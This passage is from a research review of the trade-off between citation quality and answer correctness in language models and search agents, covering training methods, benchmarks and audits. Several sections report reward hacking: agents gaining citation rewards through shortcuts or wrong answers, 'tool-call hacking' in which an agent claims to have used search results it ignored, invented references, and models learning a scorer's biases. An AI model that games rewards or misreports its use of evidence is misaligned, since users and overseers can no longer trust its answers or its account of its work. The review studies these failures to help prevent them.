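| Model | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.4 → 41.6 | 69.5 → 77.7 | 12.8 → 10.6 | 38.3 → 59.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.7 → 38.9 | 77.7 → 74.9 | 11.3 → 9.9 | 43.0 → 50.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 38.6 → 43.1 | 69.7 → 71.3 | 14.4 → 12.7 | 31.2 → 39.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.4 → 39.5 | 71.0 → 76.8 | 14.0 → 12.1 | 42.7 → 55.3 |
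| Qwen-2.5-14B | 42.0 → 43.5 | 69.5 → 76.0 | 15.7 → 13.7 | 41.9 → 56.9 |

On ASQA, four of the five models improved on both measures. On ELI5, every model cited better but gave fewer correct facts. Weak retrieval is probably the reason, because the filter also removes true sentences that ELI5's passages don't support. Passage-grounded scores would test this explanation, but the researchers didn't report them.

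They also tested HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Citation F1 rose for all five models on both datasets. Correctness rose on both for the two Qwen models, but fell in five of the six tests of the other three models. The researchers suggest that the evidence step is poorly suited to such questions, because a passage that supplies only one of the needed facts may look useless by itself.

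Most of the citation gain doesn't depend on using the same model for filtering and scoring. The original filter, TRUE, also produces ALCE's citation scores, which could have inflated the gain. When the researchers replaced TRUE with DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, as the filter for 200 ASQA questions, citation F1 fell only from 80.1 to 79.2.

The same experiments used APO to train each of the five newer models. On both ASQA and ELI5, every model had a lower citation F1 with APO than with few-shot prompting, so APO's success with Llama-2-13B did not extend to these models.

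### Separate rewards for answers, citations and refusals

Reinforcement learning lets researchers reward each goal directly. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward $R_i$. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The strength of the push is the answer's *advantage*:

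$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Their method, Ground-GRPO, has two stages. In the first, the model practises on 300 questions that the documents can answer, with these rewards for each statement:

| Statement | Answer reward | Citation reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a reference answer, correct citation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contains a reference answer, incorrect citation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
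| Contains no reference answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model can't earn a citation reward with an irrelevant statement, such as one on the length of a football match. The rewards also give it no incentive to omit a correct fact when the source is uncertain. If the chance of citing correctly is $p$, the expected reward for including the fact is $0.5 + 0.5p - 0.5(1-p) = p$, which is never negative. A false statement receives no reward or penalty, so these rewards do little to discourage generation hallucination.

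The second stage uses 3,000 questions, some of them unanswerable. The model gets up to 1 point for refusing an unanswerable question and 0.5 for attempting an answerable one, in addition to the earlier rewards.

Sim and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning (working through the problem in text before answering). Averaged over ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, training raised the reasoning models' answer score by 8.0 points, citation F1 by 11.3 and refusal score by 15.2. However, Sim and colleagues also write that these models' answer scores stayed within 5 points of the untrained models', which is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 8.0. The improvement in citations is therefore clearer than the improvement in answers.

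Without reasoning, the largest gain was in citation F1, at 16.4 points. But Qwen3-4B's answer score on ASQA fell from 62.5 to 51.3, while its citation F1, calculated from the other published scores, rose from about 69.5 to 74.9. Sim and colleagues conclude that training for grounding made this model less correct. Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning went from answering 1–4% of questions to answering all of them, even though the second stage should have taught it to refuse some.

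Reasoning may help because the model can compare the passages and decide whether to answer before it writes a sentence. CAGE's map and FineRef's draft let the model do something similar. But the reasoning and non-reasoning Llama models also had different earlier training, so the effect of reasoning is uncertain in that comparison. The Qwen comparison isolates this effect better because the same model can run with or without reasoning.

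### How search agents can earn citation rewards with wrong answers

Search agents look for their own evidence, often over dozens of steps. Developers usually train them with an *outcome reward*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. An agent can get this reward by guessing or by checking only part of the question. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) added a reward for evidence, called citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR).

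Consider the question "Where was the man born who captained the winning team at the World Cup that Mexico hosted in the 1980s?" The answer is Lanús, near Buenos Aires, the birthplace of Diego Maradona. Before training, a language model splits the question into simple statements, called rubrics, with blanks for the names the agent must find:

1. Mexico hosted [tournament] in the 1980s.
2. [Team] won [tournament].
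3. [Player] captained [team] at [tournament].
4. [Player] was born in [place].

After the agent answers, a judge model makes three checks:

- **Names:** the final response must fill in all the blanks in a rubric.
- **Citations:** the cited web pages must support the completed statement.
- **Connections:** a chain of supported statements must link the rubric to the final answer.

Suppose the agent names Jorge Valdano, another member of Argentina's winning team, and correctly gives his birthplace as Las Parejas. The cited pages support rubrics 1, 2 and 4 but not the claim that he was captain. Without rubric 3, nothing connects Valdano's birthplace to the tournament, so only rubric 4 counts and the agent scores 1/4. If the scoring didn't check connections, this wrong answer would score 3/4.

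The checks can miss wrong answers because they don't compare the names with the correct ones. If a web page wrongly gives Buenos Aires as Maradona's birthplace, an agent that cites it can satisfy all four rubrics and still be wrong. The total reward must therefore prevent good evidence from making up for a wrong answer.

Let $R_o$ be the outcome reward and $\hat{R}_r$ the share of rubrics satisfied, divided by the highest share in the group. Adding the rewards independently would give

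$$R = (1-\alpha)R_o + \alpha \hat{R}_r$$

Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the evidence reward by the outcome reward:

$$R = (1-\alpha)R_o + \alpha R_o \hat{R}_r$$

They call training with this formula C-GRPO and set $\alpha$ to 0.3. A wrong answer now gets no reward, however good its citations are, while a correct answer gets at least 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for its evidence.

The table shows invented results for eight attempts at the Maradona question. Each cell gives the reward and then its difference from the group's average:

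| Attempt | Rubrics satisfied | Outcome only | Independent rewards | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanús, fully checked | 4/4 | 1.00 / +0.75 | 1.00 / +0.73 | 1.00 / +0.77 |
| Lanús, by a shortcut | 2/4 | 1.00 / +0.75 | 0.85 / +0.58 | 0.85 / +0.62 |
| Buenos Aires, from the wrong page | 4/4 | 0 / −0.25 | 0.30 / +0.03 | 0 / −0.23 |
| Five attempts that ran too long | none counted | 0 / −0.25 | 0 / −0.27 | 0 / −0.23 |

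The outcome reward gives the shortcut and the full check the same score. Independent rewards score them differently, but they also give the wrong answer an above-average score, so training makes it more likely. C-GRPO scores the two right answers differently while making the wrong one less likely.

The problem is worse early in training, when all eight attempts may fail. With independent rewards, the wrong answer "Buenos Aires" would get 0.30 and the other seven attempts 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage of "Buenos Aires" would be about 2.6, the same as a single right answer would get in a group of failures. Making $\alpha$ smaller wouldn't help, because the division cancels it. Under C-GRPO, all eight rewards would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

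Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on an agent with 4 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on examples of good searches. The table shows accuracy on four sets of difficult search questions, when the agent could use up to 128,000 tokens:

| Further training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Outcome reward only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
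| Evidence reward for every attempt | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |

Accuracy on all four benchmarks was highest when the agent received the evidence reward only for right answers, and lowest when it received the reward for every attempt. Raising the weight $\alpha$ to 0.5 also reduced accuracy on every benchmark, to 42.4 on GAIA. Zhang and colleagues think a high weight distracts the agent from finding the right answer.

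With C-GRPO, a 30-billion-parameter agent scored an average of 6.0 points higher than with outcome-only training under the same token limit. Its evidence also improved. On BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved, it satisfied an average of 4.5 out of 10.1 rubrics before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after outcome-only training and 5.2 after C-GRPO. The drop after outcome-only training suggests that this training encouraged shortcuts.

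One question described a hospital charity, a city of stone buildings and a bus depot before asking who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The outcome-only agent guessed that the city might be Ottawa, never determined which city it was, and still gave the right answer from an article about the road. The C-GRPO agent identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited evidence for the earlier clues as well.

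These counts are not citation F1. The judge considers all the cited pages together (up to 20), so a response could attach the wrong page to a sentence and still satisfy the rubric. The judge also checks only the facts in the question. The method needs questions with this chain-like structure, so it can't be applied directly to open questions such as those in ELI5.

### Citations that earn a reward without being used

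A correct answer with a supporting citation may still not depend on the cited page. The agent might be able to answer without searching, and search only because training rewards it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this *tool-call hacking*. Entailment scores can't detect this problem of citation faithfulness.

They demonstrated it by replacing the text of the search results with the single word "content". An agent trained only on format and final answers wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step. An agent trained with their method marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

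In their method, also called Proof-of-Use, the agent must state after each search whether the results helped and, if so, which ones. A simple citation reward pays +1 if this statement has the right format and the cited results exist. An agent could earn that by citing any result at random, so Ma and colleagues added a test of whether the evidence affects its judgment. They replace the cited text with something irrelevant and measure the probability that the agent still calls it helpful:

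$$\text{reward} = p(\text{helpful} \mid \text{real text}) - p(\text{helpful} \mid \text{replaced text})$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7. If it falls only to 0.85, the agent hardly used the text, and the reward is 0.05. When the agent has called the results unhelpful, the researchers insert a relevant-looking passage and reward a rise in the probability instead.

Another reward scores the final answer. Early in training, it depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy improves, it depends more on whether the answer is correct. The total reward is the average of the three rewards.

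Unlike C-GRPO, this design can give an agent some reward even when its answer is wrong, yet accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Proof-of-Use and compared it with an agent that had the same search tools but only format and answer rewards. On HotpotQA, a language model judged 67.2% of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers correct, against 61.7% for the other agent, and accuracy was 4.2 to 10.6 points higher across all seven test sets. Scores based on word overlap also rose on all seven, but by only 0.6 points on one and 1.6 on another.

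Independent rewards may have done less harm here partly because most attempts soon earn the full citation reward, which then cancels out when GRPO compares attempts within a group. The gradual shift towards correct answers probably helps too. When the researchers removed the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed, so rewarding only correct answers isn't always safest.

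However, the test only measures whether the agent's verdict of "helpful" depends on the evidence, and an agent could learn to base that verdict on the evidence while still answering from memory. Ma and colleagues also don't report citation F1, so their results show better accuracy and more attention to evidence, but not how well each citation supports its statement.

### Where both measures rose

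Changing the order of the passages can also improve citations with little effect on answer correctness. In a 2026 study of legal questions, better ordering raised citation faithfulness by 2.7 to 5.0 points and changed correctness by less than 0.5 points.

The table shows changes in points from few-shot prompting unless the first column names another baseline. CAGE, Trust-Align and Ground-GRPO measure correctness with the answer score from Trust-Score, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable across all rows. Proof-of-Use is absent because it has no citation score.

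| Method and model | Test | Correctness | Citation quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineRef, MistralOrca-7B | ASQA | +2.9 | +29.3 | Both rose |
| VeriCite, Llama-3-8B | ASQA | +3.2 | +8.3 | Both rose |
| CAGE, Qwen-2.5-7B | ASQA | +2.0 | +9.9 | Both rose |
| Ground-GRPO, reasoning models (against the untrained models) | Average of three datasets | +8.0 | +11.3 | Both rose |
| C-GRPO, 30B agent (against outcome-only training) | Search questions | +6.0 | 4.0 → 5.2 rubrics satisfied | Both rose |
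| FineRef, MistralOrca-7B | ELI5 | +0.6 | +33.0 | Correctness stood still |
| Legal re-ranking (against the original order) | Legal questions | Under 0.5 either way | +2.7 to +5.0 (citation faithfulness) | Correctness stood still |
| Trust-Align, Qwen-2.5-7B | ASQA | −3.9 | +8.1 | Correctness fell |
| VeriCite, Llama-3-8B | ELI5 | −2.2 | +20.8 | Correctness fell |
| CAGE, GPT-5.5 (against GPT-5.5 alone) | ASQA | −4.8 | +21.6 | Correctness fell |
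| Ground-GRPO, Qwen3-4B without reasoning (against the untrained model) | ASQA | −11.3 | +5.4 | Correctness fell |
| VeriCite, Gemma-2-9B | ASQA | +3.2 | −2.8 | Citation quality fell |

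## Do current AI assistants and research agents show the same trade-off?

CAGE made GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cite better but lowered their answer scores, so recent commercial models can show the trade-off when they work from five fixed passages. It is harder to tell whether everyday products show it too, because they search the live web and often face questions that have no reference answer. Most studies of these products measure either how often the answers are right or how well the citations support them, but detecting a trade-off requires both scores for the same systems.

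An early audit seemed to find one. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had annotators judge cited answers from four search engines, with 1,450 queries for each:

| Search engine | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5 | 58.7 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7 | 68.7 |
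| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6 | 11.1 |

Usefulness and citation precision had an almost perfect inverse correlation (−0.96), though across only four systems. Usefulness rose with citation recall, however, in every engine except YouChat, which supported few of its statements.

Liu and colleagues think copying explains the result for precision. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to the wording of the pages they cited. Copying this closely makes it almost certain that the cited page supports the sentence, but it can leave the question unanswered. Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Under APO's list of errors, those statements would count as irrelevant but supported.

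However, the audit measured perceived usefulness rather than correctness. Before checking a response's citations, the annotators rated how far they agreed that it was "helpful and informative". They had no reference answers, so a confident false answer could get full marks. The average rating was 4.50 out of 5, even though the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. The audit therefore shows that the engines with the most precise citations seemed slightly less helpful, but it does not show that they were wrong more often.

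### Research agents that search more

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents in *Cited but Not Verified*. They describe a set of 130 queries, but the published success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 queries per model. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it.

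The last check, called "Fact Check", measures whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant, but Fact Check scores ranged from 39% to 77%.

The differences between providers don't establish that citing more reduces accuracy. Onweller and colleagues conclude that it does because OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored below Anthropic's. But Google's models scored lowest without citing the most. The published Fact Check scores average 62% for Anthropic's five models, 50% for OpenAI's four and 47% for Google's two. Scores also vary widely within a provider, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 52%, and they overlap between providers, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both at 59%.

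OpenAI's models produced a validly cited report for every query, while Anthropic's did so for 83–97% of queries. If Anthropic's models failed on harder queries, scoring only the remaining reports would raise their scores.

A second experiment avoids these problems by comparing each model with itself. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. The table shows their Fact Check scores:

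| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores fell by an average of 42 percentage points, while nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. This is good evidence that these agents' citations get worse when the agents search more. But the experiment varied the amount of searching, so it doesn't show what would happen if an agent made the same searches and cited more of the results.

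The samples may also be small. At 70 tool calls, for example, Claude's scores of 97.9% for relevance and 61.7% for Fact Check are consistent with 46 and 29 out of 47 citations. If the samples are that small, the slight changes from 50 calls onwards could easily be due to chance.

Onweller and colleagues' explanation is information overload, in which the model mixes up facts from too many pages. The scoring rule may also contribute. It compares each cited page separately with the whole sentence, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages would probably fail twice, whereas it would get full marks under ALCE. An agent that has read many pages is likely to write more such sentences, so its Fact Check score could fall even if every fact had a source.

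There is no correctness score to compare with the fall in citation support, so we can't tell whether more searching helped the agents find more right answers, which would be a trade-off, or simply made the reports worse.

### Citation rates and correct answers about the news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, did measure correctness. For 14 days in February 2026, they gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about details in that day's BBC News reports, 2,100 questions in all and in six languages. They also counted how many responses contained at least one web address:

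| Chatbot | Accuracy | Responses with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.54). But with only six chatbots, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship in either direction.

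A citation rate also doesn't measure citation quality, since a chatbot that attaches an irrelevant page to every answer has a rate of 100%. The result is a good reason not to treat links as a sign of accuracy, but it isn't evidence against a trade-off between correctness and support.

Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,497 chatbot errors. They attributed 32.7% to "source divergence", where the chatbot found a page on the right topic that gave different details. For instance, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but chatbots answered from English-language pages that gave 10–12%. Such an answer scores 0 for correctness, even though its citation could fully support it. Another 38.8% of errors were attributed to the chatbot finding nothing sufficiently relevant.

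News questions are also unlikely to show the kind of trade-off that comes from models answering from memory, because the events happened after the models were trained. Accuracy was 89–97% with web search but only 51–61% without it (guessing among five options would give 20%). A chatbot that relied more on memory would therefore answer fewer of these questions correctly, though it might do better on questions about older facts.

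Memory matters more when an assistant can choose whether to search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, offered a search tool to gpt-5.4-mini and gemini-3.5-flash. The first used it for only 50.3% of 380 requests, while the second returned search evidence for 88.2%. When gpt-5.4-mini didn't search, its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters and cited nothing. The audit's figures are counts, so they don't show whether the uncited answers were less accurate.

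### Why supported answers can be right more often

Evidence from medicine covers both answer correctness and citation quality. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians saw its answers and judged whether each cited source supported them. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the citations and the majority decided.

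CORA was correct on 92.9% of questions when at least one citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% when none did. Easy questions tend to have well-known answers that also appear in the sources, so correctness and support rise together across questions within one system. This is compatible with a trade-off between the two when a developer changes the system.

The table gives invented results for two assistants that answer the same 100 questions. Assistant A fills gaps from memory, while assistant B keeps closer to its passages:

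| Assistant | Supported answers | Correct when supported | Unsupported answers | Correct when unsupported | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57 (95%) | 40 | 24 (60%) | 81 |
| B | 85 | 68 (80%) | 15 | 4 (27%) | 72 |

For both assistants, supported answers are much more likely to be correct. Yet B gives 25 more supported answers than A and 9 fewer correct answers. The correlation in Chanda and colleagues' data can help someone decide which of CORA's answers to trust, but it can't show whether training CORA to cite better would make it more or less accurate.

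The correlation may also be somewhat overstated. The physicians were told to judge support separately from correctness, but someone who knows an answer is right may be quicker to accept a vague source for it.

A supportive citation did not guarantee a correct answer, either. The percentages correspond to 24 wrong answers, and physicians considered a citation supportive for 11 of them. When a physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Improving the citations on wrong answers could therefore make users worse off.

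Chanda and colleagues also compared five models with and without CORA's retrieval. On 2,207 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 points for GPT-5 and by up to 8.6 for weaker models. On 437 open questions about recent cases, the gains were 3.4 to 22.7 points. Adding sources and citations therefore did not lower any model's overall accuracy. But the comparison covered only the questions for which CORA classified its evidence as sufficient, less than half of each set. It excluded the questions that the sources covered poorly, where earlier benchmarks suggest that keeping to the sources reduces accuracy most.

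Everyday conversations show a similar correlation at the level of single claims. For ChatGPT conversations that users donated for research, the five-point factuality ratings from Amani and colleagues varied with where each claim had support:

| Where the claim had support | Average factuality |
|---|---|
| In the citation directly after it | 3.47 |
| In another citation in the answer | 3.35 |
| In a search result that ChatGPT did not cite | 3.33 |
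| Nowhere in the cited or retrieved pages | 2.84 |

A claim's factuality score depends much more on whether the assistant found evidence for it than on whether the assistant cited that evidence in the right place. Claims whose evidence ChatGPT found but didn't cite scored almost as high as properly cited ones. Moving or adding citations could therefore raise citation scores considerably without changing how accurate the text is. Different models rated different companies' assistants, so we can't tell from these data whether the assistant with the best citations is also the most or least factual.

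### One added instruction

The best test for a trade-off is to change one thing in a system and measure the system before and after. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, came close to doing this with AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia.

In AI-Q, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator agent combines the notes into a report. A fact can lose its citation at any of these steps. Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences in the final reports to the agent that introduced the problem, and found that 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning statements that its notes didn't support.

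The rest were citation mistakes, and fixing some of them could make the report less complete. If the orchestrator dropped a citation that was in its notes, restoring it doesn't remove any facts. But if it used a note that had no citation, the simplest fix is to leave the information out.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes on 50 research questions. One added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt not to use information "which is not backed by citations". The other gave it extracts from the sources in place of the researchers' notes. Each cell shows the score and its standard error:

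| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| With the instruction | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |
| With source extracts | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |

Neither change significantly affected report quality, so there is no sign of a trade-off. The improvement in citations is also uncertain, because the instruction raised recall by 5.1 points, about one standard error assuming the two sets of reports are independent. A question-by-question comparison might be more precise.

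The larger problem is that RACE, the quality score, doesn't measure correctness. TrajectoryKit, another system in the study, often attached invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them, and its citation recall was 7.1%. Its RACE score was still competitive with that of a system whose recall was 28.5%. Since invented statistics hardly affect the score, it might also stay the same if an instruction removed some true ones.

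### Asking for references without a search

A request for citations can have a very different effect if the model has no sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether such requests, and the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, lead to more invented references. Its hypotheses and analysis methods were pre-registered, meaning they were public before any model answered a question.

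The main test used 12 versions of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They included *base* models, which have learned only to predict text, and *post-trained* versions of the same models, which were trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Each answered 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure ones, and a third had no correct reference.

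The models had no retrieval in this set-up. Only the language model that checked the references could search the web.

Every question came with several different prompts. One asked for at least two academic citations. Since a longer answer has more room for references, a *length-matched* prompt asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The table shows the estimated share of post-trained models' responses that contained an invented reference:

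| Prompt | Responses with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| Question only | 34.3% |
| Longer answer, no mention of sources | 45.5% |
| At least two citations | 73.8% |

Asking for a longer answer accounts for about 11 points of the increase, and asking for citations adds another 28. The second figure depends on a correction. The registered method accepted every reference that a database search had marked as real, but only 12 of 20 checked by hand had been marked correctly, so Naboulsi had 6,852 of them judged again. Without the correction, asking for citations adds 12.6 points, still well above the 5-point threshold set in advance.

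Part of the effect is due to the models giving more references, since a response counts if it contains even one invented reference. Adjusting for the number of references makes the effect much smaller but doesn't remove it.

For the original three base models, asking for citations lowered the estimated rate from 9.0% to 0.8%. These models seldom cited anything, so this doesn't mean base models are more honest. A fourth base model, added later, invented more references when asked for citations.

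Post-training also had a large effect. On questions about obscure works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Most of the increase appeared after ordinary fine-tuning, before any preference training. The data didn't confirm Naboulsi's prediction that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, a pattern one might expect if training rewarded models for appearing well sourced. The models may just have been following the instruction to cite something.

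Asking a model for citations when it has nothing to cite can therefore cause attribution hallucinations. Assistants with web search can copy real URLs, and they invent links far less often, so these percentages don't apply to them. The study also didn't score the answers, so it can't show whether asking for references made them less correct.

### Measurements of newer models

*LifeSearch* (2026) tests 12 research agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 203 practical tasks. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scores reports from 16 agents on breadth and depth of coverage. Among dedicated research products, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 49.5, Perplexity's 46.1 and Qwen's 35.2. Coverage is close to answer correctness as ALCE measures it, but a report with full coverage can still have poor citations.

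*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) examined only which search results ChatGPT cites. It found that even results below the fifteenth position were cited 24.0% of the time with GPT-5.3 Instant and 19.0% with GPT-5.5 Instant. These rates don't measure whether the cited results support the answers.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measures how often citations support the claims of a small agent that writes from research papers. At best, the cited papers supported about 58% of its cited claims. The study also checks whether the agent found the right papers, because an agent can score well on support while "confidently citing the wrong things".

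The main studies differ in what they can say about a trade-off:

| Study | Measure of the answer | Measure of the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Perceived usefulness | Support |
| Onweller and colleagues | None | Support |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Correctness | Counts only |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correctness | Support, as judged by physicians |
| Amani and colleagues | Factuality, as rated by a model | Support |
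| Hirsch and colleagues | Report quality | Support |
| Naboulsi | None | Whether the reference exists |

The two studies that measure both truth and support, in dermatology and in everyday conversations, compare questions or claims within a system. The experiment on search depth could provide the missing comparison between settings with little extra work. Some of its queries came from BrowseComp, which has reference answers, so scoring the agents' final answers to those queries would show whether the extra searches that weakened the citations also made the agents right more often.

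## Do higher scores show that hallucination has fallen?

Several training methods raised both answer correctness and citation F1 on ASQA. This is evidence that the trade-off can be avoided, but it is weaker evidence that hallucination has fallen, because both scores can rise even when an answer gains a false statement and keeps all its bad citations.

Suppose the World Cup prompt includes a fourth passage, which correctly lists France as the 1998 host but wrongly lists Spain as a co-host in 1986. The model adds two sentences to its original answer: "France hosted the 1998 World Cup [4]. Spain co-hosted the 1986 World Cup [4]."

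| | Original answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Citation F1 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Generation hallucinations | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution hallucinations | 1 | 1 |

The sentence about France raises correctness, and the false one about Spain does not lower it. Citation F1 rises because passage 4 supports both new sentences. The unsupported sentence about the United States remains, but it is now one sentence in five instead of one in three.

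### What string matching counts

A model can also raise its correctness score by guessing. If it names Mexico, Italy, the United States, France, Spain, Brazil, Argentina and Germany as the hosts, its short-answer recall is 4/4. Its answer precision would be 4/8, but ALCE reports precision only for QAMPARI.

Results on QAMPARI show why precision matters. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the dataset's list questions with and without passages. Recall-5 was 32.9 without passages and 20.8 with five, while precision was about the same, at 19.8 without and 20.8 with. By the dataset's count, roughly four in five of the listed names were wrong in both cases, so the model probably gave more wrong names as well as more right ones when it had no passages.

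String matching also misses correct answers. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) describes a response to a question about influential European film directors. The response calls Federico Fellini "Il Maestro" and spells Ryszard Boleslawski as Richard Boleslavsky, so a string matcher may miss both. The matcher may also give credit for Jean-Luc Godard, whom the response mentions only as an inspiration for another director. ALCE's lists of alternative names help only if they are complete. A model trained on a dataset's own answers can learn which forms of a name the matcher accepts, and score higher without getting more facts right.

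These misses can be common. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) tested models on invented facts and scored 171,228 answers both by exact match and with a language model as judge. The two methods disagreed on 32.0% of the answers, and in every case the judge accepted an answer that exact match rejected. When models received more passages with varied content, the judge's score rose but exact match fell, because the answers became longer. ALCE's short-answer recall has the opposite bias, since it looks for the string anywhere in the response. A judge doesn't necessarily catch false additions either, since this one was instructed to accept any answer that contained the reference answer.

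Answers can also change while the score stays nearly the same. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward for using evidence. Training changed 89.9% of its answers to 948 ASQA questions, but short-answer recall only moved from 29.9 to 29.7. The researchers don't claim that the new answers were better grounded.

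### When the same model selects and scores

Citation F1 is also less reliable for AGREE because Ye and colleagues used TRUE both to choose the system's training examples and to score the finished system. AGREE may therefore have learned to write sentences that TRUE classifies as supported, including some that a person would call unsupported.

The human evaluation of ALCE gives a rough idea of how large this effect might be. It included the system that used TRUE to pick the best-cited of four ChatGPT answers. The table shows how much this selection improved the citations, first as scored by TRUE and then as scored by people:

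| Dataset and measure | Scored by TRUE | Scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, citation recall | 75.3 → 83.9 (+8.6) | 74.7 → 79.3 (+4.6) |
| ASQA, citation precision | 74.4 → 80.8 (+6.4) | 76.6 → 81.9 (+5.3) |
| ELI5, citation recall | 52.8 → 63.0 (+10.2) | 50.8 → 59.7 (+8.9) |
| ELI5, citation precision | 50.4 → 60.6 (+10.2) | 52.4 → 60.6 (+8.2) |

Human raters confirmed just over half of the gain in citation recall on ASQA and almost nine tenths of it on ELI5. Training alone, without repeated search, raised AGREE's citation recall on ASQA by 12 points with Llama-2-13B. If similar shares of that gain held up, about 6 to 10 points would be real. The share could be smaller for a trained model, because it can pick up TRUE's biases from thousands of examples.

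APO took its training labels from Self-RAG instead, but Self-RAG and TRUE could still make some of the same mistakes. For instance, both could accept a passage that mentions the right names but doesn't establish the claim.

### Do citation scorers work equally well on every dataset?

Even an independent grader can be accurate on one dataset and poor on another. Ding and colleagues compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported a sentence. They used 1,610 sentences from four datasets and another 2,150 from HAGRID.

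The table shows four of the scorers. BERTScore compares the words of two texts in context, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents. The last column shows results for Claude Opus 4.8, which rated a smaller sample. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
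|---|---|---|---|---|---|
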